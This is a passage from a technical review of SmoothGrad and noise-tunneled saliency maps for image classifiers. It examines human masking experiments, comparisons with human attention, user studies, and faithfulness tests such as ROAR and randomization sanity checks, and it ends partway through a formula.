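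The experiment measured two outcomes, accuracy and image-level consistency. Accuracy is the share of correct choices, and guessing would give 0.5. Image-level consistency is the correlation between people's accuracy on the masked photographs and on the originals. Suppose people recognize a zebra 98 percent of the time in the originals, a dog 90 percent and a distant bird 75 percent. If masking lowers these rates to 90, 80 and 60 percent, accuracy drops, but the order stays the same and consistency is perfect. If masking makes the bird the easiest to recognize and the zebra the hardest, consistency is negative.

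With noise-tunneled saliency, the lowest accuracy was 0.84, when 5 percent of the pixels were visible, and the lowest consistency was 0.40, at 10 percent. We can't tell how much the choice of pixels contributed to the high accuracy, because the study had no condition with randomly chosen pixels. People might have done nearly as well with any 5 percent that fell on the object.

The lowest consistency is barely above the 0.38 for photographs with the background removed, a score that Muzellec and colleagues interpret as a failure to explain human recognition. Noise in the human data is unlikely to be the main reason for either number. They report a reliability above 0.8 for every dataset, so two conditions with the same underlying pattern should correlate at around 0.8 or higher. The high reliability also makes it less likely that the cut-out objects scored poorly only because people found nearly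 all of them easy.

People recognized objects more accurately with noise-tunneled saliency maps than with Bubbles maps at all six pixel budgets. The reported p-value of 0.016 is the smallest that a one-sided version of this test can give with six pairs, since all six differences would favor noise tunneling by chance once in 64 times. The evidence for higher consistency is weaker (p = 0.07, one-sided). The network's maps kept pixels that were more useful for recognizing the objects, but they may not have been better at preserving which photographs people found hard. The Bubbles maps might also have performed better with more than 50 random masks per photograph.

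People's accuracy and consistency fell faster with Deconvolution masks than with noise-tunneled saliency masks as fewer pixels were visible. This is direct evidence that noise-tunneled saliency selects pixels that are more useful to people. But Deconvolution had come last in the tests between networks, so it is an easy method to beat.

Memory may also have raised accuracy. Muzellec and colleagues say that each person saw each image only once, but they report 8,640 trials from 56 people, or about 154 each. With only 40 photographs, an average participant must have seen almost four masked versions of each. Someone who recognizes an elephant when half of the pixels are visible may later recognize it more easily from 5 percent. The problem could be worse in the thesis, where people completed about 350 trials with 50 photographs. A random order would spread the benefit across methods, but sparse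 masks would still look more informative than they are.

### Networks in place of people and monkeys

Muzellec and colleagues also tested whether a network could replace people in these experiments. They showed masked photographs only to the network and compared its responses with how people, monkeys or neurons responded to the original photographs.

| Test | Who or what saw the masked photographs | Source of the responses to the originals |
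|---|---|---|
| Human masking test | People | People |
| Network in place of people | ConvNeXt | People |
| Monkey behavior | Self-supervised ResNet-50 | Two macaque monkeys |
| Neural recordings | Self-supervised ResNet-50 | Neurons in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex |

(A self-supervised network learns from images without category labels. The inferior temporal cortex is a brain region that is important for recognizing objects.)

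ConvNeXt's accuracy on photographs masked with its own noise-tunneled saliency maps matched people's accuracy on the originals about as well as the Bubbles results did. The difference was not significant (p = 0.684), but a test based on six pixel budgets could easily miss a real difference. The team had human data only for the 40 reserved photographs, so they must have used the same photographs to choose ConvNeXt as the most human-like network and to test how well it replaced people. This could exaggerate the match, but it wouldn't favor noise-tunneled saliency over Deconvolution, because both used ConvNeXt.

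The comparison between those two methods contains an error. In the October 2025 version, Muzellec and colleagues report that noise-tunneled saliency matched people significantly better than Deconvolution, with t(5) = 1.888 and p = 0.009. That t-value with five degrees of freedom gives p = 0.059 for a one-sided test and 0.118 for a two-sided test, and neither is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. They may have mistyped 0.059 as 0.009. They list the paper as under revision at *Communications Psychology*, so the published version may correct the number.

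The results for monkeys were stronger. Two macaques performed the same recognition task with the original photographs. The network's accuracy on masked photographs matched theirs better with noise-tunneled saliency than with Deconvolution (p = 0.019, one-sided). The correlation for noise-tunneled saliency came close to the 0.79 correlation between the monkeys and people.

The researchers also recorded from electrodes in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex. They used linear regression to predict the activity at each recording site from the network's internal responses. The network's responses to masked photographs predicted the recordings better when the masks came from noise-tunneled saliency than when they came from Deconvolution (p = 0.017, one-sided).

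These comparisons are indirect evidence about the monkeys, who never saw a masked photograph. The network already resembled the monkeys on the original photographs, so a mask that hardly changed its responses would preserve the resemblance. The results suggest that noise-tunneled saliency keeps more of the pixels the network relies on, but they don't show whether a monkey could recognize an object from those pixels.

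All of these t-tests treat the six pixel budgets as independent observations, but the same photographs appear at every budget, and the top 5 percent of pixels are also part of the top 10 percent. A consistent difference across budgets suggests that the result doesn't depend on one cutoff, but it provides little evidence about whether the result would hold for different photographs or another network. A better analysis would resample the photographs and, in the human tests, the participants.

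### Would any compact patch do?

None of the human evidence shows whether smoothing itself helps. Muzellec and colleagues tested only one other attribution method on people, deconvolution, which uses a different backward pass from noise-tunneled saliency and doesn't smooth the map. Their methods section names Captum but doesn't give the noise level or the number of copies. Captum's default setting would average absolute rather than signed gradients.

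Smoothing may help people just by grouping the visible pixels into patches. The comparison with Bubbles provides some evidence against this. Bubbles maps are blurred and made from broad, round windows, so they should select compact regions, yet people were less accurate with them at every budget. Grouping alone therefore doesn't guarantee high accuracy. But Bubbles may have selected the wrong regions, so the comparison doesn't show whether grouping helps when the patches are in the right place.

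Scattered pixels also have an advantage, since they can cover the whole object. Suppose an elephant fills 20 percent of a photograph, and a mask shows 5 percent of the photograph's pixels, all of them on the elephant. Pixels spread evenly over the elephant would reveal one in four of its pixels and give a rough impression of its whole shape and color, while grouped pixels would clearly show a quarter of the animal, which might be its head or a featureless patch of skin. The better arrangement probably depends on the object and on how many pixels are visible.

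No independent group appears to have replicated either study. Al-Ghetaa and Kohitij Kar, the thesis supervisor, also co-wrote the later paper, and both studies used MS COCO photographs of the same ten object types. Noise-tunneled saliency did rank highly in the later paper, which used more networks and a better procedure for choosing the method. That paper is a useful follow-up, but another laboratory might use different photographs, software settings and ways of making masks.

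### An experiment that would isolate smoothing

To isolate the effect of smoothing, researchers could keep the network, photographs and number of visible pixels the same, and vary only how they choose those pixels. Comparing six kinds of mask would distinguish between the main explanations.

| Mask | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Plain saliency | How well people do without smoothing |
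| SmoothGrad | Whether averaging signed gradients helps |
| Absolute SmoothGrad | Whether the benefit depends on positive and negative gradients canceling |
| Plain saliency, blurred until its top pixels are as grouped as SmoothGrad's | Whether grouping alone explains the benefit |
| SmoothGrad map from another photograph | Whether the location of the groups matters |
| Random pixels within the object's outline | Whether people need only to see some of the object |

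Each person should see only one version of each photograph, so that remembering one mask can't help them with another. The researchers should also fix the noise level, the number of noisy copies and the number of pixels shown before looking at any human data.

Such an experiment would be feasible. Suppose the true accuracy is 84 percent with SmoothGrad and 80 percent with plain saliency. If we ignore variation among people and among photographs, an 80 percent chance of detecting this gap requires about 1,440 trials for each kind of mask. That is 36 answers for each of 40 photographs, the same number per image as in the study by Muzellec and colleagues. All six masks would take 8,640 trials, also the total they report. If each person saw each photograph once, the experiment would need 216 participants.

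A difference in consistency would be much harder to detect because the precision of the estimate depends on the number of photographs as well as the number of answers. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.6 from one of 0.5 with the same reliability would take roughly 760 photographs if the errors in the two correlations were independent. Using the same photographs for both masks would reduce this number, but 40 would probably still be too few. Researchers could also repeat the experiment with the top-ranked pixels hidden and the rest visible. If people still recognized the objects easily, the hidden pixels would be sufficient for recognition but not necessary.

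## What do other studies with people find?

Some studies compare attribution maps with records of human attention, such as where people look in a photograph. Others give people the maps and test whether this helps them understand a classifier. One study compared 64 kinds of network map with human attention, and a noise-tunneled map ranked first. In another, SmoothGrad helped people predict a classifier's answers in two out of three scenarios. Neither study establishes that adding noise was the reason, and two smaller experiments found no reliable benefit from SmoothGrad.

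### Six measures of human attention

Langlois, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity*, mapped human attention in 25 photographs. They collected three new measures through 4,050 completed online tasks and took three more from an earlier eye-tracking study.

| Measure | What people did |
|---|---|
| Patch ratings | Rated how recognizable or informative a small circular piece of the photograph was |
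| Change sensitivity | Judged whether a red dot on the photograph had moved between two showings |
| Spatial memory | Placed a dot where they remembered seeing it; the next person started from that position, for 20 rounds |
| Free viewing, object search, saliency search (three measures) | Looked at the photograph while an eye tracker recorded their gaze |

The resulting maps often disagreed. The three eye-tracking maps had correlations of 0.72 to 0.86 with one another, but only 0.14 to 0.17 with the spatial memory map. A researcher who validates a saliency map against "human attention" could reach different conclusions depending on the measure. To deal with this, Langlois and colleagues combined the six maps into one that captures as much of their shared variation as possible and accounts for 53.3 percent of the variance in the six measures.

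They then computed maps from ten networks with six attribution methods each. Three of the methods are Guided Backpropagation, its product with the image, and a noise-tunneled version that averages the maps from 30 noisy copies of the image at a noise level of 10 percent. The other three are Grad-CAM and two of its relatives, Score-CAM and CAMERAS. Four more networks had built-in attention modules, which learn during training to give some regions more weight. These networks gave one map each, for a total of 64 maps per photograph.

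The best match with the combined human map, a correlation of 0.71, came from noise-tunneled Guided Backpropagation on AlexNet, one of the simplest networks in the study. The three Guided Backpropagation methods averaged 0.51 across networks, compared with 0.38 for built-in attention and 0.27 for Grad-CAM and its relatives. The type of attribution method explained 35.9 percent of the variation in the results, and the choice of network explained 25.3 percent.

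### Does this conflict with MAPS?

Guided Backpropagation, in its noise-tunneled form, ranked first in the study by Langlois and colleagues. This doesn't contradict the ranking by Muzellec and colleagues, because Langlois and colleagues tested neither plain saliency nor its ordinary SmoothGrad version. Al-Ghetaa tested all three, and noise-tunneled saliency on VGG-16 came first, though that test measured agreement with people's recognition performance, not with a map of their attention. Deconvolution came last in MAPS, but that doesn't imply that Guided Backpropagation should do badly, because the two methods use different rules for the backward pass.

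It is harder to tell whether noise tunneling improved Guided Backpropagation. The paper's appendix lists results of 0.63, 0.64 and 0.68 for the noise-tunneled version on three other networks. All are well above the 0.51 average, but that average covers all ten networks, including a vision transformer, and all three Guided Backpropagation methods. A fair test would compare the smoothed and unsmoothed maps network by network.

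Blurring may also have removed much of the difference between smoothed and unsmoothed maps, because it reduces speckle. Some methods produce much grainier maps than others, so Langlois and colleagues blurred the maps from each network and method by whatever amount gave the highest correlation with the human maps. They tried blurs with a standard deviation of up to 30 pixels on maps 100 pixels wide. Fitting the blur to the human data didn't noticeably inflate the winning method's correlation. When they chose the blur using 12 photographs, the correlation averaged 0.711 on those photographs and 0.710 on the other 13.

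Models that don't recognize objects can also correlate highly with human attention. Langlois and colleagues included two older models of this kind that predict where people look. One finds regions that differ from their surroundings in contrast or brightness, and the other finds enclosed regions. The best network maps predicted the human maps about as well as these models did, so part of the 0.71 may reflect properties of the photographs, such as contrast, that attract both people and attribution methods.

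### Masks from the wrong photograph

Langlois and colleagues followed up with a recognition experiment that had a control MAPS lacked. People saw a grayscale photograph for 200 milliseconds through a mask made from an attribution map, then chose the words that best described the photograph. Half of the masks came from that photograph's map. The others came from a different photograph's map, which the team rotated at random and used only if it looked little like the correct one.

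The team tested three methods on AlexNet in this way, with 1,200 completed tasks of ten trials each per method. Before the team excluded people who did very badly, each photograph had about 240 answers per method with the correct mask and about 240 with a wrong one. For all three methods, people recognized more with the correct masks than with wrong ones. They did better with correct masks from noise-tunneled Guided Backpropagation than with those from Grad-CAM or Score-CAM.

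The control shows that the maps selected more informative regions than others of similar shape in the photograph, so people weren't just benefiting from seeing any compact part of it. But the test was easier than the one in MAPS, since half of the photograph's area remained at least partly visible, compared with as little as 5 percent in MAPS. The masks also used the blur that Langlois and colleagues had fitted to the human data, so they were not purely a product of the network. Since the experiment included neither Guided Backpropagation without noise nor plain saliency, it can't separate the effect of noise tunneling from that of the underlying method.

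A more recent experiment doesn't make that comparison either. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people named objects from masked images made with four methods, including Grad-CAM but not SmoothGrad.

### Why gaze, markings, masks and accuracy disagree

Each human reference records something different. Gaze shows where people point their eyes, but they can also take in information from the edge of their vision. Bright or unusual objects may attract their gaze without helping them recognize anything, and viewers tend to look at the center of a picture. Clicks and drawings avoid these biases, but they show what people believe is important, and people can be wrong about that.

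*Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, by Müller, Thoß and colleagues, describes a 2019 study in which participants ranked pieces of a photograph by how important they were for classifying it. They mostly put pieces of the main object first, while a network gave more importance to the surroundings. New participants, who saw the pieces one by one, needed fewer pieces to identify the scene when they came in the network's order than in the human order. Someone who marks only the boat in a harbor, for example, may underestimate how much the water and the dock help. A saliency map that included the dock would then score lower for disagreeing with the markings, although the dock might make the photograph easier to recognize.

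Müller and colleagues compared several of these references in one experiment, but did not test SmoothGrad or any other noise-tunneled map. They made four masked versions of each of 60 photographs, with only 5 percent of the image visible in each. The visible regions came from people's gaze, their drawings, Grad-CAM, or XRAI, a method that adds up Integrated Gradients over segments of the image. Twenty-four people saw a word such as "desert" and then decided as quickly as possible whether the masked image matched it. The table gives their average response times in milliseconds.

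| Source of the visible region | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 881 | 980 | 1,006 |
| Drawing | 850 | 985 | 974 |
| Grad-CAM | 980 | 938 | 987 |
| XRAI | 962 | 1,210 | 1,141 |

For objects, such as lighthouses, people responded about 100 milliseconds faster to regions that other people had selected than to regions from Grad-CAM or XRAI. For indoor scenes and landscapes, they responded about as fast to Grad-CAM's regions as to the human selections, but clearly more slowly to XRAI's. The ranking of methods therefore depends on what the photographs show. Both MAPS and Al-Ghetaa's thesis tested ten types of object, so their results may not apply to indoor scenes or landscapes.

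Müller and colleagues also gave the masked images to the network that the attribution methods were explaining. Its results largely matched people's on which attribution method worked better for each type of photograph, but not on the regions that people had selected. This offers some support for ranking attribution methods with networks before testing them on people, as Muzellec and colleagues did. It also suggests that networks are less reliable for testing whether an attribution map beats a human reference such as Bubbles.

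How human-like a map appears also depends on how human attention is measured. Müller and colleagues report that in their earlier study, *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (2023), Grad-CAM maps of objects resembled people's drawings much more than their gaze. The study found that gaze and Grad-CAM were least similar for landscapes, where people looked around the whole scene but Grad-CAM usually highlighted one area.

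ClickMe is a much larger collection, in which people used a mouse to mark the parts of photographs that matter for recognition. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) uses it to compare networks. For each photograph, the researchers rank the pixels by importance to people and to the network, and correlate the two rankings. They then divide the average correlation by the agreement among people, so a network that matches the human maps as well as people match each other scores 1. They found a trade-off between networks' accuracy and their agreement with people, and developed a training method to improve that agreement. Because the main comparison is between networks and not attribution methods, the study doesn't show whether noise tunneling helps.

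*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a follow-up analysis of vision transformers with and without this extra training, shows how much the type of map matters. The training greatly changed the transformers' gradient maps. But maps made from their internal attention weights had a correlation with ClickMe of 0.38 with the training and 0.393 without it. Someone looking only at the attention weights would conclude that the training had not made the network more human-like.

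Object masks mark the whole object without indicating which parts people need to recognize it. Attribute masks, such as those in the RIVAL10 dataset, outline features like ears and wheels separately, but an outline of a dog's ears doesn't establish that anyone uses them to recognize the dog.

The choice of formula for comparing a map with a mask can reverse a ranking. Suppose a dog covers 10,000 pixels. Map A highlights 500 pixels, all on the dog's face, and map B highlights the whole dog plus 10,000 pixels of background.

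| Score | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of highlighted pixels that are on the dog | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Overlap divided by the total area that the map or the dog covers | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Map A does better on the first score and map B on the second, but neither score measures which map would help a person recognize the dog. In *Unpacking the Evaluators*, Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026) compared several such scores with four kinds of reference: the object's full area, its boundary, a box around it and a single point. They conclude that researchers can't treat agreement with a reference as a fixed measure of a map's quality. Their experiments had no human participants, and their comparisons with the references didn't include SmoothGrad.

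The same difficulty arises with gaze. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared eye-tracking data with maps from three types of network, using photographs of birds, chest X-rays and pictures of facial expressions. For one type, Vision Mamba, some maps had an almost perfect score for covering the areas people looked at, but almost no linear correlation with their gaze. This could happen if a map spread some importance over nearly the whole image, because it would cover everything people looked at without showing where they looked most. Stefani and colleagues used Grad-CAM, two related methods and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a network's output back through its layers according to fixed rules. They did not test SmoothGrad.

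Accuracy on masked photographs is the most direct measure of whether a map contains enough information for recognition, but it also depends on how the visible pixels are arranged. Müller and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people classified images more accurately from connected regions than from scattered pixels. This is consistent with smoothing helping by grouping pixels, but the study compared different attribution methods, which also select different parts of the image.

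### Learning to predict a classifier

A map can help someone understand a classifier even if it looks nothing like human attention. For example, if a classifier distinguishes huskies from wolves by detecting snow, a useful map would highlight the snow and not the animal.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues tested whether attribution maps help people learn how a classifier behaves. They recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and analyzed data from 723 of them. In each of three rounds, participants saw five photographs with the classifier's answers, usually along with attribution maps, and then predicted its answers for seven new photographs. The new photographs came without maps so that people couldn't read the answers from them.

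Each person saw maps from only one method. A comparison group saw no maps, and another saw maps of regions that tend to attract the eye, which had nothing to do with the classifier. There were three scenarios:

- **Husky or wolf:** the classifier relied on the background, and people had to discover this bias.
- **Leaves:** the classifier distinguished two plant families by details such as veins, which most people wouldn't know to look for.
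- **Foxes:** an ImageNet network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and people had to work out when it would fail.

The next table shows people's accuracy with each kind of map divided by the accuracy of those who saw no maps, averaged over the three rounds. A score of 1.20 means that people who saw that kind of map were 20 percent more accurate.

| Maps | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
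| Plain saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Input × Gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

SmoothGrad was the only method that did significantly better than no maps in both of the first two scenarios. By the final round with huskies and wolves, people who had learned from SmoothGrad maps predicted 78.0 percent of the classifier's answers, compared with 62.9 percent for those who saw no maps. No method helped significantly with the foxes.

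Colin and colleagues describe SmoothGrad as the most useful method they tested. It was the most consistent, but Grad-CAM had a higher average over the three scenarios (1.11 against 1.09). SmoothGrad's advantage over plain saliency is also uncertain. The two tied on leaves and plain saliency did slightly better on foxes, so the case for smoothing depends on huskies and wolves, where SmoothGrad led by 0.14. In that scenario, Integrated Gradients' 0.15 lead over having no maps was not significant. With about 30 people in each group, SmoothGrad's lead over plain saliency would probably not have been significant either.

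If the advantage is real, smoothing may have made the maps easier to read. Colin and colleagues estimated how complex each method's maps were by how well the maps compressed as image files. Methods with simpler maps tended to be more useful in the husky and wolf scenario, but the pattern was unclear in the leaves scenario. The methods that scored best on a standard test of faithfulness were among the least useful to people.

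A map may show that the classifier used a fox's ears, but not whether their shape, size or color affected its answer. Smoothing can't fix this, because removing speckle only makes the location clearer. Colin and colleagues found that the highlighted regions of the two kinds of fox looked very similar, and that maps were generally less useful when these regions were more alike.

### Caption or picture?

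SmoothGrad did much worse in a test by Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They trained networks to classify photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption written on it. One network's captions always named the right object, and another's were random. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions to estimate whether each relied more on the picture or on the caption.

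Fifty people then looked at sets of four images with maps from either SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network, and how confident they were. They correctly identified the more important one 52 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

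Each person did six of these tasks, for 300 answers in total. If we treat the answers as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 46 to 58 percent, so the maps could have had a small benefit. Kim and colleagues don't give separate accuracy figures for the two methods, but they report that whenever one method conveyed the right answer, the other failed to. SmoothGrad therefore succeeded in some conditions, but viewers could not tell which ones.

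The failure may be partly due to how people read the maps. Suppose a caption covers 1,000 pixels with an average importance of 0.8, and the picture covers 40,000 pixels with an average of 0.05. The picture's values add up to 2,000 and the caption's to 800, but the caption would look much brighter. A viewer could easily conclude that the network relied more on the caption, even if the map were accurate.

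Been Kim, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, three of the five people who introduced SmoothGrad, also co-wrote this study, so they had little reason to make SmoothGrad look bad. However, the paper's purpose was to introduce an alternative to saliency maps that measures how much a concept such as "striped" affects a classifier. Asking people to weigh a picture against a caption suits that alternative better than it suits a map of individual pixels.

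### Choosing between two models

*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested people with some experience in machine learning, who are closer to the intended users of these maps. The participants' main task was to choose between two networks for detecting trains and buses. One had learned from correctly labeled photographs, and the other from mislabeled photographs of cars, vans and trucks, so it detected the wrong vehicles. A second task was to predict whether blurring part of a photograph would change a network's answer.

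Participants first studied 32 examples. One group saw SmoothGrad maps, one saw Grad-CAM maps, and one saw an "oracle", an artificial map that Im and colleagues designed to point to the right answer. In each of these groups, about half saw maps only with the examples, and the rest also saw them during the test. Another group saw no maps.

| Maps | Choosing a network | Predicting the effect of blur |
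|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, examples and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

SmoothGrad produced both the highest and the lowest accuracy in choosing a network. After Im and colleagues corrected for six comparisons, neither differed significantly from accuracy without maps. The drop to 48.9 percent came close to significance, with p = 0.010 against a threshold of 0.0083.

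Im and colleagues analyzed data from 42 people in seven groups, about six per group, which is too few to settle the matter. Their reported margins of error match what we would get by treating every answer as independent, but each person answered 15 questions about choosing a network. One or two unusually good or bad participants could therefore shift a group's result substantially. We can learn little about SmoothGrad in particular from the lack of a significant benefit, since even the oracle maps, which were meant to reveal the answer, had no significant effect.

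People's written comments suggest why seeing maps during the test might do harm. Of the 18 people who saw maps only with the examples, seven said they had compared new photographs with similar earlier ones. Only one of the 18 who also had maps during the test said this, and most of that group described interpreting each map separately. Interpreting maps this way can distract people from simple patterns. In the blur task, if the network had found no train or bus before blurring, its answer tended not to change afterward. Five of the six people without maps noticed this, compared with three of the 24 who saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM.

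## Do smoothed maps show what the model relies on?

Smoothed maps only partly show what the model relies on. SmoothGrad maps change when a network learns something different, and they can predict its response to large changes in an image better than plain saliency maps can. But the improvement is small on photographs, and in experiments where researchers knew which part of an image a network was using, SmoothGrad did not reliably highlight that part.

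Agreement with human attention doesn't establish that a smoothed map shows what the model relies on. In the study by Langlois and colleagues, noise-tunneled Guided Backpropagation matched human attention best, but Guided Backpropagation produces almost the same map when random numbers replace the network's learned weights.

### Removing pixels and retraining

One test of a map's faithfulness is to gray out the pixels it ranks highest and measure how far the network's accuracy falls. Accuracy may also fall because the network has never seen a mostly gray photograph. When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90 percent of the pixels from ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. Networks trained from scratch on photographs with 90 percent of the pixels missing reached 63.53 percent, so most of the drop came from unfamiliarity rather than lost information.

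In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) measured how misleading removal tests can be without retraining. They set a network's weights by hand, so they knew which pixels mattered and could rank attribution methods correctly. A common test reveals pixels in order of importance and tracks the network's output. Its ranking of the methods had a correlation of 0.42 with the correct one. When they made the network respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colors, as trained networks often do, the correlation fell to 0.02.

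Hooker and colleagues avoid the problem with a procedure called ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

1. Train a network and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average color. Make separate versions with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of the pixels replaced.
3. Train a new network from scratch on each altered training set.
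4. Measure its accuracy on the test images altered in the same way, and average the results of five such networks.

Lower accuracy means a better map, because the removed pixels held information that the new network could not find elsewhere. Hooker and colleagues first checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative. They removed the 12 useless features first. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held steady until all 12 were gone.

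They then applied ROAR to ResNet-50 networks. Removing the highest-ranked 90 percent of pixels leaves only the lowest-ranked tenth. They also ran the reverse experiment, keeping only the highest-ranked tenth. The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy on Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs, and Food-101, a set of food photographs. On unaltered photographs, accuracy was 66.65 percent for Birdsnap and 84.54 percent for Food-101.

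| Ranking | Birdsnap, lowest tenth left | Birdsnap, highest tenth left | Food-101, lowest tenth left | Food-101, highest tenth left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.12 | 37.24 | 68.37 | 68.13 |
| Plain gradient | 56.08 | 57.51 | 78.36 | 78.82 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02 | 64.64 | 83.14 | 83.30 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40 | 55.32 | 8.34 | 73.05 |
| VarGrad | 9.23 | 55.03 | 15.69 | 74.24 |

By the ROAR standard, SmoothGrad did worse than plain gradients, which did worse than choosing pixels at random. Removing the 90 percent of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points on either dataset. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random removal, as they also did on ImageNet, where removing the pixels they ranked highest reduced accuracy to 11.09 and 10.41 percent, respectively.

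### The effect of discarding the sign

The table suggests a less damaging explanation for SmoothGrad's poor result. For plain gradients and SmoothGrad, giving the new networks the highest-ranked tenth of pixels or the lowest-ranked tenth made almost no difference. Hooker and colleagues ranked these maps by signed value, so the bottom of the ranking contains the pixels with the most negative derivatives. The score is also very sensitive to those pixels, so removing the top 90 percent leaves some of the pixels that matter most to the network.

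Squaring the values ranks pixels by the size of their gradients, regardless of sign. When Hooker and colleagues squared the plain gradient without adding any noise, its results went from worse than random removal to slightly better. Squaring therefore explains part of SmoothGrad-Squared's success, but its large lead over random removal also requires averaging over noisy copies. VarGrad gives similar results because the average gradient was close to zero in many images, which makes the variance nearly equal to the mean square.

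ROAR's result for SmoothGrad therefore applies to signed rankings, not to the absolute values that people normally use for photographs. Hooker and colleagues also didn't test Absolute SmoothGrad, Captum's default, which is more like SmoothGrad-Squared than the signed average.

Another odd result in the table is that new networks reached about 65 percent accuracy on birds when given only the tenth of pixels from either end of SmoothGrad's ranking, compared with 38 percent for a random tenth. Both ends may contain informative pixels. But the pattern of missing pixels also depends on the original network's response to the photograph, so a new network could learn to recognize a species partly from that pattern.

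### A bias toward blurry maps

ROAR may also favor maps whose top pixels form large patches. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed 90 percent of the pixels from bird photographs in two ways, neither of which used a network to choose the pixels. The retrained networks reached 61.95 percent accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but only 5.33 percent when they formed a single random rectangle. Neighboring pixels tend to have similar values, so a network can fill in scattered gaps but not a large hole.

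Song and colleagues then blurred attribution maps before running ROAR. Blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal levels. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons using ROAD, a variant that others designed to correct flaws in ROAR. A blur that ignores the network cannot add information about it, so a sound test of faithfulness shouldn't consistently reward one. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) similarly reports that smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR results level with those of the best methods.

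Song and colleagues give an extreme example in which a map gets a perfect score without containing any information about the model. Suppose each image has two black-or-white pixels and its label depends only on the first. An accurate map highlights whichever pixel the model uses. If that is the second pixel, ROAR removes it, and the new network can still predict the label from the first. A rule that always highlights the first pixel scores better because removing that pixel always removes the information about the label, yet the rule gives the same map for every model.

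Hooker and colleagues observed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, while other methods remove more scattered pixels. This could mean that the two methods correctly identify what the network uses, or just that they make large holes in useful places, and the ROAR results don't show which.

### Randomizing what the network learned

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tests a weaker requirement. If a map shows what a network learned, it should change when the network has learned something else, or nothing. In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network to memorize them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The network trained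 on shuffled labels matched those labels on more than 95 percent of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers had random weights. When the model was trained on shuffled labels, the Guided Backpropagation maps changed, but they still highlighted most of a handwritten digit and could easily convince a viewer. SmoothGrad maps, like plain gradients, changed substantially when the labels were shuffled.

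Taking absolute values can hide such changes. For Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient, the correlation between the signed maps before and after randomization fell to about zero almost immediately, while the absolute maps still showed the outline of the bird in the photograph. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar difference for SmoothGrad when only the last layer of a ResNet-50 was randomized.

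| Map | Rank correlation with the original map, signed | Rank correlation, absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.10 | 0.62 |

The last layer determines how the network's features count toward each category. An absolute map that hardly depends on this layer may show where the network detects any features, rather than which features support "dog". However, Yeh and colleagues generally multiplied their maps of photographs by the pixel values. If they did so here, the photograph would account for some of the similarity.

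A network's structure can also produce outlines without training. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network with one small filter, a layer of ReLU units and a final sum. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are on, so it is constant across a uniform area and changes at an edge, where different units are on. Gradient maps of this network, including SmoothGrad maps, therefore resemble the output of an edge detector even when the filter is random.

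The results of randomization tests also depend on the images. If a digit is the only thing in a picture, even an untrained network's map may fall on the digit because there is nothing else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, and trained one network to identify a digit and another to identify a shape in the same picture. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that the network had learned to identify, so Guided Backpropagation may be more informative than its failure in the original tests suggests. Passing a randomization test shows that SmoothGrad's maps depend at least partly on the network, but it doesn't establish that the network relies on the highlighted pixels.

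### Infidelity and sensitivity

Yeh and colleagues measure faithfulness by using a map to predict how the score will respond to a change in the image. Let Φ be the map, x the image and I a change to be subtracted from it. The infidelity is

average over I of (I · Φ − [S(x) − S(x − I)])².

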